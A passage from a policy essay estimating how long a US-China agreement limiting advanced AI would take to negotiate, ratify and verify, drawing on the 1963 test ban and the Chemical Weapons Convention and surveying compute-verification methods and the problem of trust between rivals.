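All of these averages leave out failed negotiations. A negotiation that collapsed has no signature date, so it cannot be in a dataset of signed agreements, however long it lasted. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli) introduced a database of 170 negotiations, all of which led to an agreement. Research on trade has the same gap. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose) uses data from 88 regional trade agreements to study the time from the start of talks to their conclusion. Moser and Rose mention that the worldwide Doha round had already lasted over a decade with no end in sight, but its total length could not yet be measured.

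Suppose, for example, that ten pairs of governments open talks. Six pairs sign after three years each, and the other four are still talking after ten. A dataset of signed agreements would give an average of three years. But together the ten pairs have spent 58 years negotiating and produced six agreements, which is nearly ten years per agreement. If the chance of success is the same in every year of talks, a new pair should also expect to wait about ten years.

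Guest deals with this by making his forecast conditional. The four years apply only to negotiations that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe or point of no return came first. He estimates a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously, assuming widespread alarm in both countries and a determined campaign for an agreement. He gets this figure by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies settle on what they want by a 70% chance that serious talks with China follow. Both are guesses, because he found no usable data on how often proposed agreements get made.

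Separating the two questions this way is sensible, but people quoting the result can easily leave out the condition. "About four years" applies only to the 40% of cases in which the governments negotiate seriously.

### The test ban of 1963

The treaty that banned most nuclear tests is an example of both a very fast negotiation and a very slow one. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, alarm about testing began with radioactive fallout. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union proposed ending tests as part of a broad disarmament plan.

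For the next three years, the Western powers refused to end testing without progress on other arms control measures. The two sides also disagreed about verification. The Soviet government argued that no country could test in secret, because others would detect the explosion. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

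Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened on 31 October 1958 and continued almost without a break until 29 January 1962. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, they broke up after 353 meetings. By then, much of the disagreement was over how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept at most three, while the United States had first asked for twenty and eventually came down to seven. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet Union did not raise its limit.

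Negotiations sped up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes how the crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who began to discuss a test ban again in private letters. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. On 2 July, Khrushchev publicly called for a ban that left out underground tests. This made the dispute over inspections irrelevant, because both sides believed they could already detect tests everywhere else. The talks began on 15 July, and negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

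It is hard to say how long this treaty took, because the answer depends on when you start counting. It was signed more than eight years after the first Soviet proposal, four years and nine months after the Geneva talks began (close to Guest's average), and eight weeks after Kennedy's announcement.

Even in hindsight, the date of the risk awareness moment is uncertain. Fallout had frightened the public by 1954, nine years before the treaty, while the missile crisis came less than ten months before it. Counting from the missile crisis supports the follow-up's estimate of one to two years, but counting from 1954 gives a period longer than Guest's upper limit. The risk awareness moment for AI would be similarly hard to identify as it happens. In 2023, the follow-up gave a 44% chance that American policymakers had already reached it. If they had, Guest's central estimate would put the signing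 of an agreement in 2027.

The ten days in Moscow followed long years of discussion, so they don't show that frightened governments can negotiate from nothing in ten days. According to the State Department's history, those years clarified each side's views and reduced their differences. Burr and Montford note that the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the basic terms were available four years before the signature. Agreement came when Khrushchev became willing to accept them.

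The treaty that was negotiated quickly also restricted less. It reduced fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued. A quick AI agreement might similarly cover only what each side can already observe from outside. That would help if the most dangerous work is visible, but it could also encourage companies to move that work where it is harder to observe.

### The chemical weapons ban

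The Chemical Weapons Convention required all its members to destroy their stocks and accept inspections, including of private industry, so it is closer to what Guest had in mind. Governments prepared for it over many years. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists draft treaties from the 1970s and talks between the superpowers from 1976 to 1980. The Committee on Disarmament (1980), the negotiating forum in Geneva, set up a working group on 17 March 1980 and at first asked it only to define the issues a negotiation would have to address.

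Formal negotiations on the treaty began in 1983. Their chairman wrote in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that success had seemed reachable since the mid-1980s, but that a real sense of urgency had developed only in 1991, at least five years later.

Once the negotiators were in a hurry, they settled old disputes quickly. One was whether armies could use riot control agents such as tear gas in war. Police use these chemicals legitimately, but if armies could use them too, it would be hard to tell a permitted chemical weapon from a forbidden one. The disputed wording had stayed unchanged in the draft for years, and negotiators came close to consensus only in the last week of talks, on a rule that banned the agents as a method of warfare but did not restrict police use.

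The negotiators also resolved a late surprise in about four months. In February 1992, the Russian foreign minister told the conference that his country, one of the two largest owners of chemical weapons, might be unable to destroy them within the ten years that everyone had long accepted. Russia also said it might not be able to ratify the treaty. By late June, the draft let countries start later and destroy less at first, as long as they sped up afterwards, and allowed only a conference of all members to extend the final deadline.

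These last months are probably the best evidence for Guest's view that fear would shorten an AI negotiation. They are also a reason not to expect too much from fear, because the urgent phase began with a draft that already had most of its provisions. An AI negotiation that started after the alarm would also have to rush the drafting, which was the slow part.

The conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992. The table divides the history of both treaties into the same stages.

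| Stage | Test ban | Chemical weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | May 1955 to October 1958, about three and a half years | 1970s to 1983 |
| Formal talks | October 1958 to July 1963, nearly five years with interruptions | 1983 to September 1992, about nine years |
| Final text to signature | 11 days | 4 months |
| Signature to entry into force | 66 days | 4 years and 3 months |

### From signature to entry into force

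After signing a treaty, each country usually has to ratify it under its own procedures before it becomes binding. The treaty itself sets how many ratifications it needs. Guest's four years end at signature, so ratification takes additional time.

The test ban treaty needed ratification by only its three original parties to come into force, according to the text reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Kennedy still had to campaign for it. Burr and Montford report that the American military chiefs approved it only on conditions, including better means of monitoring the Soviet Union. The Senate held long hearings, debated for almost three weeks and consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The treaty came into force on 10 October, four months to the day after Kennedy announced the talks.

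The chemical weapons ban took effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates its entry into force to 29 April 1997, so the 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, more than three and a half years after countries began to sign. Governments did not hurry to ratify it. The United States signed on 13 January 1993, but the treaty did not reach the Senate until that November, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

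The rule for the comprehensive test ban, which also covers underground explosions, is even stricter, because certain named countries must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and the American Senate later rejected it by 51 votes to 48. According to EBSCO, nine of the required countries had still not ratified it by August 2026, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under such a rule, any one of the named countries can keep a finished agreement out of force indefinitely.

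An agreement between the United States and China could take effect once both ratified it and let other countries join later, as the 1963 test ban treaty did with its original parties. This would save years, but France and China never signed that treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. Countries outside an AI agreement could likewise continue the work it restricts if they had enough chips, which is why Guest's proposal includes export controls.

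Guest expects little delay after signature. He gives a 70% chance that an AI agreement would be either fully in force or informally mostly followed within six months of being signed. Governments can obey a treaty before they have to, and they can use the wait to prepare. Stock records in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the commission responsible for setting up the new inspection body first met on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the signing began.

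Six months is plausible for two frightened governments negotiating a rule like the one from 1963, but it looks optimistic if the Senate has to ratify the agreement before companies must comply. Adding six months to the 3.3-year average would give almost four years before the agreement took effect, even with no delay in starting the talks or organising inspections.

### Informal and temporary agreements

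Governments can avoid ratification by agreeing less formally. Guest thinks a treaty would suit such far-reaching restrictions best, but he sees a 40% or higher chance that the agreement would at least begin as something less formal. This could be an executive agreement, which an American president can make without the Senate's consent, or a temporary arrangement until a treaty is ready.

The nuclear powers informally stopped testing during the test ban negotiations. On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of formal talks if the Soviet Union did the same. All three powers rushed to test more weapons before the talks began, and the Soviet Union's last test was on 3 November. After that, none of the three tested for nearly three years. The informal halt took ten weeks to arrange, while the treaty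 took more than eight years.

The testing moratorium was also much easier to leave than the 1963 treaty. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, although it would give notice before testing. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out 31 tests in the next three months, by the JFK Library's count. The 1963 treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. For a rival trying to catch up after a breakout, the difference between two days' notice and three months' could determine whether it has a response window at all.

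A temporary agreement may also be quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-lived. One explanation is that negotiators fight harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. The end date may not cause all of this difference, since governments might also be more likely to include one when the subject is less contentious. If even half of the effect carried over to AI, adding an end date would shorten a four-year negotiation by a year.

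Negotiators would then have to use the extra time well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from 1958. When the halt ended, negotiators still had not agreed how many times a year inspectors could visit the Soviet Union.

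## Estimating how long verification takes to put in place

Inspectors in a data centre couldn't tell by looking at the chips whether they were serving customers or training a forbidden model, whereas inspectors at a suspected nuclear test site would have known what to look for. An AI agreement therefore needs tools for finding out what the chips are computing. The time it takes to build and install these tools is part of the lead time L, and it could be longer than the negotiations.

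Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, list four things that a verifier would have to confirm:

1. Declarations are true, so a declared model really came from the declared code, data and computing.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large jobs.
4. Nobody has large data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

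A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations, forbidden work and undeclared jobs, but only 20% of secret data centres. A cheating government would then build a secret data centre and have a 20% chance of getting caught, however good the other checks were.

Baker and colleagues use "large" to mean work that takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months. They exclude smaller projects, partly because monitoring them would intrude on ordinary computing.

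They propose six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four points by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others.

### Checks inside the chip

The most exact method is to have chips record their own work. Leading AI chips already have versions of *secure boot*, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software could sign a certificate for every job, confirming, for example, that a model was produced from specific code and data. *Confidential Computing*, which lets a program process secret data without exposing them, would let a verifier test the model without being able to copy it. To deal with hidden data centres, the chips could also stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence.

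Some of the technology for verification already exists. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

The party under inspection owns the chips, so it could tamper with them, and it might even control their manufacture. Commercial security features have often failed against opponents much weaker than governments. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

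Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so governments might have to replace flawed chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

### Devices attached from outside

The other two technical layers use separate monitoring equipment. Both governments could examine its design, and the existing AI chips could stay in place.

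*Network taps* copy a random sample of the data that chips and servers exchange. Chips training a large model together exchange a great deal of data. The verifier can compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. Technicians could fit taps between server racks fairly easily, but these would miss the traffic within each rack. To tap every connection between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary parts, some of which they package with the chip. In 2025, there was also no complete method for using the traffic to prove that a cluster had run only the declared job.

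*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this approach in a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would use taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later verification.

*Analog sensors* record physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. They work best together with a second method, in which the verifier repeats parts of the declared training:

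1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training.
2. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training in those intervals.
4. The verifier compares the results with the developer's saved copies.

The sample can be small. If 5% of the intervals are fake, repeating 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, provided the verifier can recognise it. That can be hard, because a developer may be able to construct false copies that pass the comparison, and researchers are still working on tests to detect them.

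Repeating the declared training cannot show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, the verifier uses the sensors to estimate the chips' total work and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. This estimate always has a margin of error. With a 5% margin, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500 of them.

Researchers have begun to test the method on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an NVIDIA H200, a recent AI chip. A treaty would need such measurements across whole data centres. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much quicker to install but leave more room for cheating.

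They found that most of the open technical problems were receiving little or no research in early 2025. The grants they mention for closely related hardware totaled $4.1 million in 2024 and were expected to total $2 million to $10 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips to be monitored.

### Checks that rely on people

Hundreds of people work on a leading AI model, and any of them might reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice something, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

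A whistleblower programme would give these people regular private contact with inspectors and could offer them anonymity and financial rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. National intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the cooperation of the country they are watching.

None of this requires new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider these layers the most readily available. They are much less sure how well the layers would work, because a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people and keep them under surveillance.

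AI progress would make a secret project easier to hide. As AI took over research, the project would need fewer human researchers just as the danger grew. Managers and maintenance workers would probably remain, but inspectors would have fewer people to question, and fewer who understood what the computers were doing. The layers of verification that governments could use soonest would therefore become less reliable during takeoff.

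### From almost immediately to eight years

The table arranges the main options by how soon they could be working.

| Method | Estimated lead time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Almost none | Governments have granted access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Short | Enough people know about a violation |
| Software updates for existing chips | Months | Owners make no determined attempt to defeat them |
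| Separate monitoring devices and a jointly checked data centre | A few years | Governments make a serious effort |
| Secure monitoring built into new chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Leading chip companies develop it and the new chips spread |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most optimistic about simple methods. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verification, inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms and also rates physical inspection as ready to use, along with cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use.

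"Almost immediately" applies only once inspectors have access, and disagreement over access held up the test ban for years. Counting chips also shows only where they are. Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by using software that recognises AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has been 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

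Updates to the software on existing chips could provide further checks. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, estimates that the updates would take months but lack strong security. One such check confirms a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. According to a study that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

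*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends considering this method, along with short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips, for enforcing American export rules. Export controls would then test methods that a later AI agreement could use.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect rules about what data centres compute to become verifiable "within a few years" of serious effort. Under their scheme, governments would install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. A chart in the report rates such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Five years is the period they considered, so the scheme might be ready sooner.

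The longest estimate is for monitoring built into new chips. Ansari estimates 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. For both figures, Ansari cites *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's summary of the report gives the same range for development but no figure for deployment, so the four-year deployment figure rests on Ansari's citation.

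The development figure is also dated, since it comes from January 2024 and the paper is from April 2026. CNAS applied it only to making chips resist tampering or show signs of it. Ansari extends it to cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, which is partly a different problem.

CNAS's eighteen-month estimate, counted from January 2024, ran out in July 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip measurement of computing as a research problem and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. CNAS had assumed dedicated work by leading chip companies, which may not have started. If it hasn't, the full 5.5 to 8 years still lie ahead.

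At s = 1.9, a two-year head start lasts thirteen months, which would be long enough for only the first three methods in the table. A monitoring system that took three years to install would need a head start of 5.7 years, and new chips would need a head start of at least ten years, unless governments began the work before reaching an agreement.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about which rules the verifier has to check. Satellite images and electricity records can show whether a chip factory has shut down. A rule that companies may release powerful models only after safety tests is much harder to verify, because inspectors have to find out which models exist, how companies made them and whether the tests covered the right ones. Governments could therefore save years by choosing a blunter rule, but it would stop more harmless work.

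The estimates also assume different opponents. MIRI's quick methods could make cheating riskier without ruling it out. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: companies can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the agreement covers even that work. Their estimate of a "few years" is for a system that could work under all four conditions, so it is more impressive than the same estimate for a system that relied on owners to cooperate.

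Chips that reveal tampering, even if they can't prevent it, might be secure enough. Ansari argues that chips do not have to survive every attack by a government's best laboratories, as long as inspectors can later find evidence of the attack. International nuclear inspectors already rely on this principle. CNAS describes chips that show signs of tampering as a relatively feasible next step and expects fully tamper-proof chips to take longer. Chips that only reveal tampering require continued inspections, so a government that wants fewer visits from foreign inspectors must wait for tamper-proof chips.

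The biggest gap in the table is between adding devices to existing chips and replacing the chips. If the world's total AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has secure monitoring, and no old chips wear out, monitored chips will provide half of the total after one year and about 94% after four. Four years therefore seems a reasonable time for deployment.

But the remaining 6% is still a problem because the total has grown sixteenfold after four years, so the old chips provide as much computing power as the whole world had at the start. Anyone who controlled enough of them could still do whatever was possible then, and better algorithms would let them do more. Even if every new chip were secure, governments would have to attach monitors to the old ones, keep track of them or destroy them.

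The shortest estimates start after governments have agreed to let inspectors in, while the longer ones include the time needed to develop devices that would let governments reveal less. Whether inspections or devices come sooner depends on how much secrecy each government is willing to give up, which engineers can't estimate.

Ansari adds a different deadline, set by the spread of chip production. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, so a few governments could require monitoring features in nearly all such chips. If production spreads to more countries before the features are ready, governments may no longer be able to require them. That could happen in about the time it takes to develop and deploy the chips.

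### When fewer chips are enough

All these methods except those that rely on people start from the chips, which makes sense because chips are physical objects that are hard to make and easy to count. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so in a software intelligence explosion a verifier could count every chip correctly and still miss the software progress driving it.

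Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips several months, and an agreement monitors every data centre with at least 1,000 chips. The table shows how soon someone could train the same model in a data centre too small to be monitored. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as the recent rate.

| Speed of software progress, compared with the recent rate | Chips needed after one year | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
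|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,333 | 25 months |
| 2 | 1,111 | 13 months |
| 4 | 123 | 6 months |
| 8 | 2 | 3 months |

The last row corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's median for full automation. In that case, a limit that would otherwise have lasted two years would last three months, and new chips with secure monitoring would arrive years after the limit had stopped working.

The calculation probably exaggerates how fast small data centres would catch up. It assumes that each improvement helps as much in small training runs as in large ones, but recent research that Scher cites found that several of the most important advances help more at large scale. Two chips are very unlikely to be enough after a year, despite the calculation. The limit could still fail long before the number of chips needed fell that low.

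Developers can also get around a limit without better algorithms. Ansari cites a calculation that a company could have split the training of BLOOM, a large language model, into 58 jobs, each below a hypothetical reporting threshold. Start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays within the limit.

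Governments could lower the limit each year, but then they would have to monitor more and more universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever in this way. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can learn what new models do and prepare defences before weaker actors can build similar ones. If defences needed more time, governments could limit chip production or the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

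Limiting experiments addresses the problem most directly, and it requires inspectors to recognise forbidden research.

### Verifying limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support such restrictions. It builds on an agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025, and leaves open exactly which research governments should ban.

The task is hard because algorithmic research can require few chips. Scher cites a study finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Even in a monitored data centre with 10,000 chips, a 5% margin of error could hide about sixty such projects at once.

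But many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large models, so researchers also need bigger experiments to find out which ones are worth using. Anyone building a better model also needs somewhere to train it.

Scher's most promising proposal for chip monitoring takes advantage of this. Suppose a secret team invents a better training method on a small hidden cluster, then wants to use it in a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. The operator must submit the code before training starts. The inspectors, or an AI system working for them, compare its methods with those known before the ban and look for anything new that would advance frontier AI. They may never find the hidden cluster, but they can stop the team from using the discovery in the data centres where it would matter most.

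This check works only while the team needs a monitored data centre. If the team has a secret one large enough for the final training, the review never takes place. Better algorithms keep reducing the size required, so even this check could weaken over time.

Scher favours automated monitoring within known AI companies. AI reviewers could search code, experiment logs and documents for forbidden research and report only possible violations, which would protect legitimate secrets. Other software could check whether AI systems are writing research code or working out new algorithms. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the reviews covered everything and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. Some AI companies already scan their own systems for prohibited uses. They could easily add AI research to the list, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the scan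 misses nothing.

Human researchers are easier to watch than algorithms. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people could help advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, offer them rewards for reporting violations, and promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

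A ban would also discourage most people from trying. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. How long chip limits would last depends heavily on this figure. If both labour and computing for experiments fell to 10%, software progress would slow to about a quarter of its previous speed, according to Davidson and Houlden's equation at their median values. It would then take about eight years for the number of chips needed for the dangerous model to fall from 10,000 to 1,000, rather than the 25 months in the table. At 1%, it would take more than thirty years.

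This advantage depends on when the ban begins. Before AI can do research on its own, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and the experts may refuse to join or may tell others about it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only the chips and a copy of the AI. Its operators can make more copies at will, and a copy is much harder to detect than a human researcher. Scher notes that monitoring these AIs intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way, but governments would have to find the chips first.

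For that reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find them, and both are available now. Many methods for monitoring known chips still need substantial research. Scher is uncertain how easy the whole system would be to verify, and warns that governments could misuse parts of it for surveillance or political repression.

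When intelligence agencies find a suspicious building, inspectors have to get inside quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No country has used this right in the nearly three decades since the treaty took effect.

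## Estimating how long rivals take to build trust

A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, but each government still has to decide how much to let its rival see. That depends on trust, which in an arms agreement means believing both that the other side will comply and that it won't exploit what inspections reveal. A government can hold one belief without the other. It might be sure that its rival will respect a cap on training runs, yet expect the rival's inspectors to note which data centres its own army uses.

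Two governments can have good relations without trusting each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held hands and briefly hugged when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trust in a rival also differs from confidence in a machine, because a government can accept that a sensor is accurate and still expect its rival to misuse the readings.

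### What a kept promise reveals

Governments have to infer each other's intentions from behaviour. Small, visible commitments help because a government that plans to cheat is less likely to keep them. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that their rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival would keep every promise while an insincere one would break half. After one kept promise, officials should raise their estimate to 67%, and after four to 94%.

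Keeping an easy promise is much weaker evidence of sincerity. If an insincere rival would keep nine promises out of ten because breaking them gains it little, the estimated probability that a rival is sincere passes 90% only after 21 kept promises.

Building trust also takes time because a rival can only show that it keeps a promise when it has a chance to break it. If a rival promises to announce large training runs, others can't test that promise until it starts one. If it starts one every three months, four tests take a year and 21 take more than five years. Daily inspections wouldn't speed this up much, since they wouldn't give the rival more chances to cheat.

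Even a perfect record of keeping promises can mislead, because a government that intends to cheat only once, when it matters most, has good reason to behave well until then. During takeoff the gains from cheating would probably grow, so a rival's good behaviour in the first few months would be weaker evidence of how it would behave later.

### Why inspections can be dangerous to accept

Rivals could in principle do without much of this trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that with enough access, inspectors would notice cheating immediately and their government could respond. The rival's sincerity would then hardly matter. But the access that exposes cheating can also expose weaknesses that make a country easier to attack or outcompete. Inspections therefore reduce the need to believe that a rival will comply, but increase the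 need to believe that it won't exploit what it learns.

Their model has one government that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If we ignore the discount for future gains, the first government has no reason to cheat when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pT − k

p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two rivals together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the monitoring rival can offer as a reward for compliance. T is the gain from success compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, either through detection or because its new weapons become known. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

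For example, let S be 10, T be 50 and k be 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring has to detect at least 33% of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success is 20%, monitoring has to detect 88%. Faster AI progress would raise the chance of success per period, because a secret project would get further between inspections.

The inspected country can also safely allow only so much access. If that access gives inspectors only a 60% chance of detection, the agreement works in the slower case and fails in the faster one. The numbers are invented, but the model implies that the faster a country can arm, the more closely others have to watch it.

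Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three historical settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

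Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and reporters could watch being built. During the Cold War, Soviet security also depended on concealing weakness, and President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual surveillance flights offered the United States an intelligence windfall, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine.

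These cases are varied enough to show that the problem extends beyond nuclear weapons. They do not show how often it decides the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman did not choose negotiations at random. Their claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without this problem also seems too confident. Full access might not have satisfied a government that was already trying to remove Saddam.

### How better analysis could make agreement harder

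Limits on AI would be especially prone to this problem, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers, AI researchers and an army. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

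Better AI would help an inspector find undeclared training runs. But it would also help the inspector's government draw other conclusions from the same data, for example by combining chip failure records with satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when a rival's next model will be ready. A country that hands over data therefore has to consider what both current and future AI systems could learn from it. In a fast takeoff, those future systems might arrive within months.

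Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the first government's fear. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

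Daley gives no example of this happening, and the opposite is possible. If better analysis let inspectors detect the same violations from less data, the inspected country could reveal less. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the result depends on whether AI raises the chance of detection more than it raises the value of leaked secrets. Daley's argument is strongest where governments exchange large amounts of raw data and store them for years.

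### Inspections that reveal only a verdict

Governments could try to design inspections that reveal only whether a country is complying. If these inspections worked perfectly, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two governments with something to gain from an agreement could always make one.

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles came close to this in practice. The Soviet Union had to eliminate its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a radiation detector that told the two apart by measuring neutrons. The United States also proposed installing a sensor at a missile factory to recognise banned missiles as they left, without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations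 but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Training runs are harder to classify than missiles, which stay the same for years. The line between a safe and a dangerous run moves as algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep renegotiating what a sensor should detect. Repeated reports also leak information. If a monitor at an AI company reported each day only whether a large run was in progress, after a year a rival would know when every large run began and ended.

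A *zero-knowledge* protocol lets someone prove that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. Daley wants a broader property, "filterability", which would let the inspected side check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could achieve this against a hostile government. Even a perfect filter couldn't stop that government from analysing satellite images or spying by other means.

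A neutral inspector could do the filtering instead, by looking at everything and reporting only the verdict, but both governments would have to trust the inspector. Confidentiality-preserving inspection reduces how much rivals need to trust each other, but they still need to trust whatever does the filtering.

### From Helsinki to the missile treaty

Cold War rivals took just over twelve years to go from notifying each other of military exercises to admitting inspectors to missile sites. Each agreement in the table let the other side see more.

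| Date | Agreement | What each side let the other see |
|---|---|---|
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, with observers by invitation |
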